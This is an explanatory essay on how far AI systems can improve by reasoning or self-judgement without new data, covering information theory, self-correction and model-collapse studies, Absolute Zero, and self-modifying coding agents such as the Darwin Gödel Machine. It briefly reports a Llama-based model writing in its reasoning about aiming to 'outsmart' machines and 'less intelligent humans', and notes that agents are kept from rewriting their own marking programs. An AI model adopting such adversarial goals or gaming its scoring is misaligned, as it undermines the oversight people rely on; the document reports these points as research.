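Information theory makes part of this disagreement precise. Let $W$ be an unknown fact about the world and $X$ the data that an AI has. The entropy $H(W)$ measures the uncertainty about $W$ in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The mutual information between the data and the fact is the average amount by which the data reduce that uncertainty:

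$$I(X;W) = H(W) - H(W \mid X)$$

The last term, $H(W \mid X)$, is the uncertainty that remains after someone has drawn every valid conclusion from the data. Now let $Y$ be anything that the AI computes from $X$, with or without the help of random numbers. The data processing inequality is:

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

The output of a computation can't contain more information about the world than the data that went into it. Suppose a photograph of a number plate is so blurred that a 3 and an 8 would give exactly the same pixels. Software can sharpen the picture into either digit, but it can't recover which one was on the car. A list of registered plates might show which, but that list is more data and belongs in $X$, as does the result of any experiment the AI runs along the way.

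This is the information claim in mathematical form, and it holds for any reasoner, however intelligent. But the inequality limits what an ideal reasoner could get from the data, and real reasoners, whose computing power is limited, may fall far short of that ideal. If someone multiplies two huge prime numbers and publishes the product, it determines the two primes, so by the measure above no uncertainty about them remains. Yet finding them could take existing computers longer than the age of the universe. A faster factoring method would add no information in this sense, but it would give people an answer they didn't have.

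In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), Finzi, Qiu and colleagues try to measure what such a limited reasoner can learn. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. A short description of the rules and the learning method determines everything AlphaZero learned, so by the traditional measures it gained almost no information. Yet it became better than any human player and needed megabytes of weights to store what it had learned.

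Their measure starts with all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit $T$. Among these, it picks the program $P$ that minimises:

$$|P| + E\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record whatever the program fails to predict. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the winning program the data's "epiplexity". Epiplexity measures the structure that a reasoner with that much time can learn, while the second term measures what still looks random to that reasoner. A reasoner with more time can usually find structure in some of what looked random before.

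Researchers trained language models on three simple cellular automata, each a row of 64 cells that changes 48 times according to a fixed rule. The models had to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15 there was very little to learn, and the models learned it quickly. Under rule 30 they made no progress, because the results were effectively random to them. Under rule 54 they kept improving as they trained for longer. Generating the data took almost the same program and the same amount of computation each time, but only rule 54 produced much for the models to learn. This helps explain why training a model on data it has generated itself can work, and why the results may depend heavily on how it generates the data.

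The order of the data can also affect what a model learns. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games. Some models saw the moves before the final position, while others saw the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. The second task was harder, but with enough computing power the models learned more structure from it. An ideal reasoner would get the same information from either order. So developers may be able to get more out of existing data by rearranging it.

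Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, but Finzi and colleagues warn that this structure may not help with a particular task. AlphaZero could in principle learn everything it needed by computation, because the rules of chess determine which moves are best. The choice of a training mix resembles chess in this respect, but an AI studying the outside world lacks this advantage. For example, existing data may not show which of two new drugs patients will tolerate better, and an AI can't find out by playing against itself.

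### Choosing among 1,024 designs

An AI can use reasoning and testing together to choose a design. Suppose it has 1,024 candidates, exactly one of them is the best, and each is equally likely to be it. Since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, the AI needs 10 bits of information to identify the best design. With a perfect yes/no test, it could check whether the best design is in the first half of the list, discard the wrong half, and repeat until it found the best design after ten tests.

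Now suppose the test gives the right answer only 60 per cent of the time. The most information that one test can provide is:

$$1 - \left(0.6 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.6} + 0.4 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.4}\right) \approx 0.029 \text{ bits}$$

Dividing 10 by 0.029 gives about 344, so the AI needs at least that many tests to become almost certain. This figure is optimistic because it assumes each test can divide the remaining possibilities evenly. Many real tests examine one design at a time. Even if each such test showed without error whether a design was the best, the AI would need about 512 tests on average.

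Suppose the AI also has records of earlier experiments that nobody has analysed fully. If a complete analysis would rule out all but 16 designs and leave those equally likely, the records contain 6 of the 10 bits. The AI can get those 6 bits by reasoning, which lowers the minimum to about 138 tests. The other 4 bits have to come from new tests because, by the data processing inequality, no further analysis of the same records can provide them.

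Reasoning can also lead to a better test. If the AI finds one that is right 90 per cent of the time, each test can provide up to 0.53 bits. It then needs at least 19 tests to choose among all 1,024 designs, or 8 to choose among the 16. Narrowing the designs and improving the test together reduce the minimum from 344 tests to 8, so the AI still needs experience, but much less of it.

These savings depend on the reasoning being right. If the AI wrongly discards the best design, no test of the remaining 16 will find it. A more careful AI might give the 16 a 90 per cent chance of containing the best design and spread the other 10 per cent over the rest. With the 60 per cent test, the minimum number of tests then rises from 138 to about 174 on average. That increase seems modest, given that the AI can then recover from a mistake.

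People can also overlook how much knowledge has been built into a system's starting assumptions. Commenters in the online discussion *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* gave this as a reason to discount the success of a program that had found scientific laws in data. The program needed little data partly because its designers had told it to look for quantities that stay constant, and had chosen a situation where that advice was useful.

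### Getting more from each experiment

In *Think Twice*, Anissimov (2013) replied to Kelly by separating two questions: how much data an intelligent agent needs to reach a conclusion, and whether experiments can run faster than people are used to.

On the first, he argues that people often have what they need for a discovery long before they make it. Ancient civilisations had the materials for hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flights came in 1783. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about 30 bronze gears, around 100 BC, and more than 1,400 years passed before anyone made anything as complex. These cases support the idea that existing knowledge has unused implications, but they don't show that an inventor could have skipped the trials, since someone who thought of a balloon in ancient Rome would still have had to build one and see whether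 it leaked.

Anissimov also describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, which takes about 168 bits to specify. He suggests that scientific breakthroughs might also need less data than people expect. But the participants had seen Napoleon's face before, and somebody who hadn't couldn't have named him even from a perfect photograph. Picking one face out of a million familiar ones takes only about 20 bits, so 168 could easily be enough. Discovering an unknown law is a very different task from recognising a known face.

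His answer to the second question seems stronger. He lists four ways to get experimental results sooner: run each experiment faster, make it more efficient, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones first. One robotic system he describes tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. He thinks a more intelligent experimenter might learn from ten experiments what a less intelligent one would need a thousand to learn. That is the same kind of saving as in the example of the 1,024 designs, and it doesn't conflict with the information claim. Anissimov says that physical experiments will be needed to check an AI's models, but he rejects Kelly's view that such experiments must keep anything like their present pace.

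Loosemore and Goertzel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, discuss the same issue for an AI that is improving itself. They think the quickest route to greater intelligence is probably faster hardware, and they accept that developing it would require a laboratory and some slow experiments. So they ask how far extra intelligence can shorten those experiments. Some may be impossible to shorten, but others may be slow only because nobody has thought of a better experiment. For example, instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, an AI might get the same information from several tiny experiments.

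Loosemore and Goertzel's main argument is that it would be an implausible coincidence if science were limited by a shortage of scientists and experiments had also already reached their maximum speed. Research laboratories today complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. Loosemore and Goertzel expect that doubling the number of scientists would lead to faster ways of experimenting.

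This is a good reason to think that experiments can go faster than they do now, but it doesn't show how much faster. It also describes a world where thinking is scarce, and AI could make thinking plentiful. If experiments now take a tenth of a project's time, they would have to go at least a hundred times faster for research to go a thousand times faster, which is the upper end of what Loosemore and Goertzel have in mind. They state this condition near the end of the essay, where they write that an AI a thousand times more intelligent than people might produce a thousand years of science in one year, assuming that the speed of physical experiments doesn't become a significant factor.

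In an online discussion of the essay, one reader objected that the AI would have to invent micro-experiments and nanotechnology without already having them. The first rounds of improvement would therefore have to rely on today's slow methods. This doesn't rule out progress, since people have always built better instruments with worse ones.

The futurist Peter Bishop raised a different problem in a reply printed with the version that Loosemore and Goertzel published in a 2012 book. They assume that the AI will be intelligent enough to understand its own design. Bishop points out that people might create an AI, especially a neural network, without understanding how it works, and that the AI might not understand itself either. It would then have little basis for predicting which changes would help, and would have to test them to find out.

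### Protein folding as a test case

The forecast that Kelly quoted included protein folding, and AI has since made great progress on it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. For many proteins, the sequence of amino acids determines the shape. A computer could in principle work out the shape from the sequence and the laws of physics, but the calculation was too difficult for most proteins, so biologists found the shapes by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein. Finding a single structure could take months or years.

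In 2020, DeepMind entered its AlphaFold 2 program in CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. It achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists can now often look up a useful structure that they would once have spent a year measuring.

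This is hard to reconcile with Kelly's suggestion that thinking may be only a small part of science. The sequences already contained much of the information needed, but people lacked a practical way to extract it. For many proteins, a computation now replaces an experiment.

But AlphaFold learned how to do this from experiments. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971. AlphaFold also compares each protein with related proteins from other species. If two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so the comparisons give clues about the protein's shape. In effect, AlphaFold uses the results of evolution's long trial and error, as recorded by biologists. Programs that relied on physics alone had never come close to its accuracy across a wide range of proteins.

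AlphaFold's developers also did not decide by reasoning alone that it worked. They could compare its predictions with known structures during development, and the contest could test it fairly only because laboratories had measured the structures it was asked to predict. AlphaFold took years to develop, whereas the forecast had allowed an AI a few hours for the harder case of artificial proteins. A much more capable AI might have needed less time, but AlphaFold provides no evidence that such an AI could have managed without the archive.

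AlphaFold is also less reliable for proteins that the archive covers less well, such as those that have no fixed shape or that change shape when they attach to another molecule. DeepMind warned that it had not validated the program for predicting the effects of mutations. A biologist who needs to know exactly how a new drug fits into a protein may still have to measure the structure.

A self-improving AI might find a similar shortcut if its developers have kept good records of their training runs. It could learn from thousands of past runs to predict the results of new ones, and skip many of them. Its predictions would probably be most reliable for changes similar to those in the records, such as a slightly different mix of training data. The records might help little with an entirely new kind of architecture, and the AI would have to train some models to test it.

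## Can a model improve by judging its own work?

A language model can get somewhat better by judging its own answers and learning from the ones it approves, but the gains tend to stop after a few rounds unless something other than the model checks the answers. Experiments in which the model is its only judge are about as close as real AI systems have come to improving by reasoning alone, because the model gets no new facts about the world and nobody tells it which answers were right.

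### Asking a model to check its own answer

In the simplest version of self-judgement, the model reviews its answer but doesn't learn from the review. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models a question, told them to look for problems in their answer, then asked the question again. On 200 school maths problems, OpenAI's GPT-4 got 95.5 per cent right at first, 91.5 per cent after one review and 89 per cent after two. The older GPT-3.5 lost only about one percentage point in maths, but a single review cut its score on multiple-choice common-sense questions from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent.

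Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues found that two of them had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Because the model stopped once it was right, revision could raise its score but never lower it. When they applied the same stopping rule themselves, GPT-4 rose to 97.5 per cent in maths and GPT-3.5 to 89.7 per cent on the multiple-choice questions. Without it, GPT-3.5 changed more maths answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The models could often produce a better answer but couldn't reliably tell which answer to keep.

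A third success came from the wording of the prompts. In a writing task with set constraints, the review prompt included instructions that the original prompt left out. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the original prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt and 75.1 after correcting itself.

One internal method, voting, did work well. GPT-3.5 got 76.7 per cent of the maths problems right with a single answer, and 88.2 per cent when it answered each problem nine times and the researchers took the most common answer. Three copies of the model debating one another also produced nine answers per problem, but reached only 83 per cent. Voting doesn't require the model to recognise a good answer. It works when the wrong answers differ enough that the right one is the most common, and fails when a wrong answer is the most common.

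Developers have since replaced these models, and researchers still disagree about the general claim. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) claims the opposite in its title. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) concerns a "self-correction blind spot" in language models. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, citing other research, says that models often fail to fix an error even when shown where it is.

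### The generation-verification gap

A model can also train on the answers it approves, which is a form of self-modification. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies such a loop. The model writes many answers to each question, 128 in the main experiments. The same model then judges each answer, for example by writing a short justification and a verdict. The researchers discard the answers it rejects, train it on the rest and repeat the process with the new version.

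How much a round can gain depends on the generation-verification gap, the amount by which a model judges answers better than it produces them. Song and colleagues measure it as:

$$\text{gap}(f) = J(f_{\text{kept}}) - J(f)$$

Here $J(f)$ is the average score of all the answers from model $f$, and $J(f_{\text{kept}})$ is the average score of the answers the model keeps after judging them itself. If the model approves right and wrong answers equally often, the gap between them is zero and the loop does not improve the model.

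Suppose a model answers a question 100 times. It gets 60 answers right, makes careless slips in 20 and misunderstands the question in the other 20. When it judges its answers, it rejects all the slips but approves the misunderstandings, because it still misreads the question in the same way. It keeps 80 answers, of which 60 are right, so accuracy rises from 60 to 75 per cent, a gap of 15 points. If training on those 80 answers works perfectly, the new version gives 75 right answers out of 100 and 25 based on the misunderstanding. It approves all 100, so the gap is now zero. The model is more accurate overall, but the misunderstanding now affects 25 per cent of its answers instead of 20.

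Real models seem to follow a similar pattern. Song and colleagues ran the loop on Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds on school maths problems, and in about four on a harder set. Larger models didn't keep improving for more rounds, but they could gain more from a single round. With one method of judging, one round of filtering closed about 15 per cent of the distance to a perfect score for the 72-billion-parameter model, and almost none of it for a model with half a billion.

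The answers also became less varied. Song and colleagues drew many answers to each question and counted the question as solved if any of them was right. By that measure, later versions of the 7-billion-parameter model solved fewer questions than earlier ones. This didn't happen when the researchers filtered with the correct answers, but it did when the 72-billion-parameter model acted as judge, since that model also approved some wrong answers. So a stronger judge may not be enough if it repeats some of the same mistakes every round.

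### When checking is easier than answering

Checking a solution can be too hard for a particular model even when it is easier than finding one, so self-judgement can fail where people often expect it to work. Song and colleagues used 4-by-4 Sudoku, a standard example of a task that is easier to check than to solve. Checking a grid means looking for repeated numbers in its rows, columns and quarters, which a few lines of code can do perfectly. Among the Qwen-2 models, only the largest gained anything from judging its own solutions, but it gained a lot. It solved 8.8 per cent of the puzzles, and about 26 per cent of the solutions it approved were correct.

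Models have less room to improve by judging their own answers to factual questions. The same family of models had a gap of less than one percentage point on 3,610 trivia questions. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, so reviewing its answer adds little.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that this is too simple. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it, and they kept that ability better when they later learned unrelated facts. OpenAI's much newer GPT 5.4 showed a similar difference on basketball scores from around 2013. It gave the right score about half the time, but accepted 80 per cent of correct scores and rejected 88 per cent of incorrect ones. Longer reasoning did not meaningfully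 improve the models' answers or their overall accuracy as judges.

If GPT 5.4 judged its own answers that well, it would keep 40 of every 50 right ones and 6 of every 50 wrong ones, so 87 per cent of the answers it kept would be right. These figures are probably too optimistic, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the incorrect scores, and a model may be more likely to accept its own mistakes than other people's. That could be why Song and colleagues found almost no gap. Even in the optimistic case, the model would only be recovering facts that its training data contained, which is consistent with the information claim.

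A model can also accept answers it should reject. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but often accepted the old one as well. A model in this state could let out-of-date answers through when filtering its own training data.

### Training without a judge

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model learns from everything an earlier model wrote, without any filtering. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and had it write a continuation of every passage. They then trained the next model on these continuations, a dataset as large as the original, and repeated the process.

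They measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Training on the real text had reduced it from 115 to 34. When later generations saw no real text, the researchers report a loss in performance of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original text, they found only minor degradation. However, this second group of models also made twice as many passes through the data, so the original text may not explain all of the difference.

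Shumailov and colleagues call this decline model collapse, and rare things are lost first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain bird, and a model writes a thousand sentences to train its successor. There is about a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the bird. The successor then cannot learn about the bird from that text, and neither can the models after it. For the simple case of repeatedly fitting a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous curve, Shumailov and colleagues prove that the width eventually shrinks to zero, so no variation remains.

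Later studies mostly confirm that real data help, but disagree about how much is needed. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable without any real data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that more human data is needed than earlier work implied, and that small fixed shares aren't enough. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a diffusion model, the kind used to generate images, still drifted away from a simple artificial dataset when 10 per cent of each round's data was fresh and real. So 10 per cent, which worked fairly well for Shumailov and colleagues, isn't a safe general rule.

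Another approach is to keep all earlier data, real and generated, and add to it each round. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes one study showing that this stops errors from growing without limit in a simple statistical model, and another arguing that it only delays collapse. The disagreement may be partly about how to define collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is much higher than that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model can collapse even if its error levels off.

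Changes to training can also delay collapse. The method in *ForTIFAI* (2025) ignores words and word fragments that a model already predicts with high confidence, and models trained this way took over 2.3 times as much generated data to collapse. In a much simpler theoretical setting, *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that generations of learners can settle on stable, structured data instead of degrading. Collapse therefore isn't inevitable for every possible learner, but developers have good reason to keep plenty of real text or to filter what their models write.

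### Self-play with a reliable judge

AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by playing against itself, improved for far longer than the models Song and colleagues studied. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, and this search usually finds a better move than its neural network would have picked immediately. The network then learns to predict the moves found by searching and the results of the games.

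AlphaZero judges its own work when its network estimates who is winning during a game, but the rules of chess determine who wins. If the network overrates a certain kind of attack, it will lose games with that attack and learn to rate it lower. The model that misunderstood a question in the earlier example got no such correction.

This also suggests that the judge's mistakes are a better explanation than a lack of new information for why the gains ended after only a few rounds. Song and colleagues say it is unrealistic to expect indefinite improvement when no additional information enters the loop. The data processing inequality does impose such a limit, but AlphaZero kept improving without learning new facts about the outside world.

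Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to do something similar for language models. In their system, one model both invents programming problems and solves them. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output. If the program adds up a list, the input might be 2 and 3 and the output 5. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from several examples. A code executor, a tool that runs programs, supplies the correct results and checks every answer by running code.

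The model also gets a reward for inventing useful problems. If it solves a problem a fraction $s$ of the time, the reward for having invented it is:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model earns no reward for inventing problems that it always or never solves, because it can't learn much from them. A problem that it solves a quarter of the time earns a reward of 0.75. As the model improves, it has to invent harder problems to earn the same reward.

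A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way raised its average score on coding and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its maths score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programming problems. Zhao and colleagues report that it beat the best earlier model of its size by 1.8 points, even though comparable models had trained on thousands of problems selected by people. The gain increased with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion.

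The "zero" in the title means that people chose none of the problems or answers for this stage of training. The model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, and the reward can only build on what the model can sometimes do already.

Zhao and colleagues also saw their models correct themselves. In one example, a model had to find an input that would make a program return 1. It worked through several lists by hand, rejecting each one that failed, until it found one that worked. Huang and colleagues had written that models can't self-correct reasoning "yet". Zhao's examples suggest that training with a reliable judge can teach a model to check its own work. The evidence is limited because the examples were selected and the problem itself stated what the output should be.

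The executor compared only the final answers, so it could not flag troubling passages in the model's reasoning. A version trained from one of Meta's Llama models wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues cite such passages as a reason for people to keep overseeing these systems.

### Does running code count as experience?

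An executor provides one of the four kinds of evidence, the computational experiment. It runs one program on one input and returns a result that the model can't influence.

The result gives no information about the world beyond the developer's computers, so it isn't outside data. Zhao and colleagues describe their system as learning from "experience", which is fair if the word includes computational experiments. They also suggest the web and the real world as later sources of feedback.

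*Absolute Zero* therefore partly supports the verification claim, since the model improved by having its answers tested. It gives little support to the pace claim, because a computer can run a short program in a fraction of a second.

But the executor tested only answers, and a better score on invented problems doesn't establish that the whole model has improved. To check that, Zhao and colleagues used benchmarks that people had written. They found that one of their 7-billion-parameter models, after training entirely on code, had improved on average but lost 1.9 points on a standard coding test.

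### Where an internal signal is enough

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes signals that a model produces itself, such as its confidence or the agreement among its answers, from feedback that comes from tools, environments or users. In mathematics and coding, using a model's own signals, for example by voting among its answers, can remove many careless mistakes. To sustain improvement for longer, developers can add a program that runs code or checks proofs. These tools are outside the model but inside the data centre, so improvement can continue without new observations of the world, provided that people have correctly specified what counts as a right answer.

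Without such a tool, developers can still combine several imperfect judgements. Song and colleagues asked the largest Qwen-2 model to judge its own answers in three different ways, which produced gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.65. Another company's model could also act as judge, but its mistakes may overlap with the first model's. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about past stock-market prices, both models were over 90 per cent accurate, but they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict.

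Self-judgement is hardest to correct for what Davidson and colleagues call aesthetic tasks. A model can learn from its own judgement if it can recognise better writing than it can produce, but no executor can detect errors in its taste. If it comes to prefer long, confident answers, it will approve more of them, train on them and produce still more. The same problem affects the choice of a training mix that might make a model better at reasoning and worse at writing. An executor can help measure the change in reasoning, but measuring the change in writing requires asking readers or using a score based on their past judgements.

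## How do self-modifying agents test their changes today?

Most self-modifying agents today test a change by making it, running the changed agent on a set of tasks and looking at the score. This is a computational experiment, like running a program to check an answer, except that it tests a whole new version of the agent. The usual loop has six steps:

1. Pick an existing version of the agent.
2. Propose an edit, often after a language model has read the record of a task the agent failed.
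3. Make the edit, which produces a new version.
4. Run the new version on tasks that a program can mark.
5. Use the score to decide whether to keep the new version, or how often to build on it.
6. Go back to step 1.

Suppose a coding agent can edit a file only by rewriting the whole file, and it often damages long ones. A language model reads the record of one such failure and proposes a tool that replaces only the chosen lines. The agent adds the tool to its own code, and the new version attempts 60 programming tasks. If it solves 15 and the old version solved 12, the system keeps the new tool.

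These agents can usually edit only the software around their language model, such as their instructions, their tools and the order of their steps. The model's weights stay the same, because retraining a large model takes far more computing power than rewriting a tool. The tasks and the program that marks them also stay the same, so the scores of different versions are comparable and an agent can't raise its score by rewriting the marking program.

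### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that improves itself in this way. They dropped the Gödel machine's requirement to prove that a change helps, which they consider impossible in practice for most changes. A new testing tool, for example, might look certain to help a coding agent but confuse it if the tool doesn't suit the agent's model or tasks.

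The experiments ran the system separately on two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent gets a real software project and a description of a problem, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot has shorter exercises in six programming languages. The starting agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. For Polyglot, Claude still edited the agent's own code, but OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the exercises.

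To make a new agent, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, reads the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the hidden tests and their results. It suggests one improvement that should help on any project, and the parent writes that improvement into its own code. Each run produced 80 new agents, one per iteration.

The archive keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The score affects how often an agent becomes a parent. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to:

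$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of tasks that the agent solves and $n$ is the number of working agents already made from it. Among agents with no offspring, one that solves half its tasks gets a weight of 0.5 and one that solves 20 per cent gets about 0.047, so the better agent is about ten times as likely to become a parent. Once the better agent has ten working offspring, its weight falls to about 0.045, and the system is about equally likely to choose the weaker agent if that one still has none.

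Keeping weak agents can be useful. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected them and ended that line of descent.

Testing every agent on a full benchmark would be expensive, so the system tests them in stages. On SWE-bench, each new agent first attempts 10 tasks to check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. An agent that solves over 40 per cent of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140. On Polyglot, an agent must solve over 40 per cent of the first 10 tasks before it gets 50 more.

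The best agent solved 50 per cent of its 200 SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent for the starting agent. Among the human-designed open-source agents whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, the best solved 51 per cent of the same tasks. On the small Polyglot sample the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues ran the starting and best agents on all of Polyglot, the gain was smaller, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

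Many of the successful edits were ones a programmer might have suggested. The agent learned to view part of a file and to replace a piece of text without rewriting everything around it. It started retrying when its first attempt changed no code or changed only the tests. It also started making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

Some of these improvements carried over to other models and tasks. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5 per cent. The best SWE-bench agent also did well on Polyglot, scoring 28.9 per cent. The agent from the Polyglot run transferred less well. It scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench. When either of two Claude models replaced o3-mini, it beat the starting agent on Polyglot by only a little over one percentage point.

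Zhang and colleagues also ran three restricted versions of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always edits the newest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The last version accepted every edit that left the agent able to edit code, regardless of the agent's score, and made almost no progress. A version that always edited the highest-scoring agent achieved well over half of the full system's gain on both benchmarks. Selection by score therefore seems to account for most of the improvement, with branching from a variety of agents adding less.

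One run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, producing a new agent roughly every four hours. The versions without self-editing or without an archive ran for the same number of iterations but cost about $10,000 each, so some of the full system's lead may come from its extra spending. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is unlikely to be the result of one lucky run.

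SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its standing as a measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It had also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Memorised answers can't fully explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain, because the same model powered the agents before and after the changes. But better tools might have helped the model use memorised answers, and faulty tests could have lowered the scores of some good edits.

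### What other systems can change

Earlier and later systems use similar loops but differ in what they can edit and how they score the results. The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), from 2024, starts with a program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then applies it to its own code. Its score depends on the quality of the programs it produces. This is a more direct measure of the ability to improve programs than a coding benchmark is, but each test takes longer because the new version has to improve several programs before it can be scored.

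Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) edits the parts of a program that a user has marked as open to change, and a scoring program supplied by the user tests each result. It mostly improves programs other than itself, but Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini, the family of models it runs on. This is indirect self-improvement, and timing the calculation was enough to measure the gain in speed.

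The Huxley-Gödel Machine, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, edits a coding agent's own software, but it chooses which agents to build on differently. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it estimates how promising an agent is by pooling the results of that agent's descendants. Suppose one agent solves 40 per cent of its tasks but its descendants average 35 per cent, while another solves 35 per cent and its descendants average 45 per cent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to build on the second. Because the success rate of each line of descent is uncertain, it draws a plausible value for each at random and expands the line with the highest value, so lines with few results still get a chance.

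Testing a modified agent's descendants measures some of the change's later effects. This partly addresses Schmidhuber's objection that a full test of a self-modification would take the machine's whole lifetime. The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate that value from a limited number of tests.

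Hyperagents goes further by making the procedure that produces edits editable too. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits it with gains in more than one field. Editing this procedure probably matters most outside coding. A coding agent that gets better at its tasks may also get better at editing itself, since both involve writing code, but an agent that gets better at marking essays has no such advantage. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another system, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a task.

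*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Recuris, a system that tests its changes more strictly than the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Recuris can change only its memory, which includes stored skills, a format for tracking progress, rules for retrieving skills and checks on whether a goal is complete. It accepts a change only if the change fixes the failures that prompted it without lowering the score on a separate set of tasks. With Recuris, Claude Opus 5's success rate on a benchmark of retail conversations rose from 72.4 to 87.9 per cent. That gain reflects the whole memory system, including its tracking of progress during a task, so it doesn't show how much the accepted changes added.

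The same kind of loop can test changes to training data. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent searches Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models and data, and chooses material to train a small model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and coding. Over five rounds, it sees the trained model's scores and revises its choices. The small model is separate from the agent, so this isn't strictly self-modification, but an AI choosing its own training data would need the same skill.

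Wang and colleagues measured the final results on questions the agents never saw. Claude Code running Opus 5 raised the average score across three small models by 2.3 points, and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol raised it by 0.6. A third agent lowered it by 0.3. These figures come from the round with the best feedback score, which was not the last round in seven of the nine combinations of agent and model. Improving in one subject could also make a model worse in another. When Opus 5 chose the data, one model's score in medicine rose from 23.7 to 38.5 per cent while its score in mathematics fell from 38.9 to 34.6.

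### Do failures suggest good edits?

Test scores help these systems choose which edits to build on, and records of failed tasks might help them think of better edits. A rising score doesn't show how much each contributes, since a system could improve by making edits almost at random and building on the ones that happen to work.

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, found a way to separate them using the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs. When the system showed o1 a failed task, it had usually picked that task at random from everything the parent had failed. If seeing the failure led to a relevant edit, the new agent should solve that task more often than the parent's other failures. For each edit, the study measured:

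$$d = Y(\text{task shown}) - \text{average of } Y(\text{other failed tasks})$$

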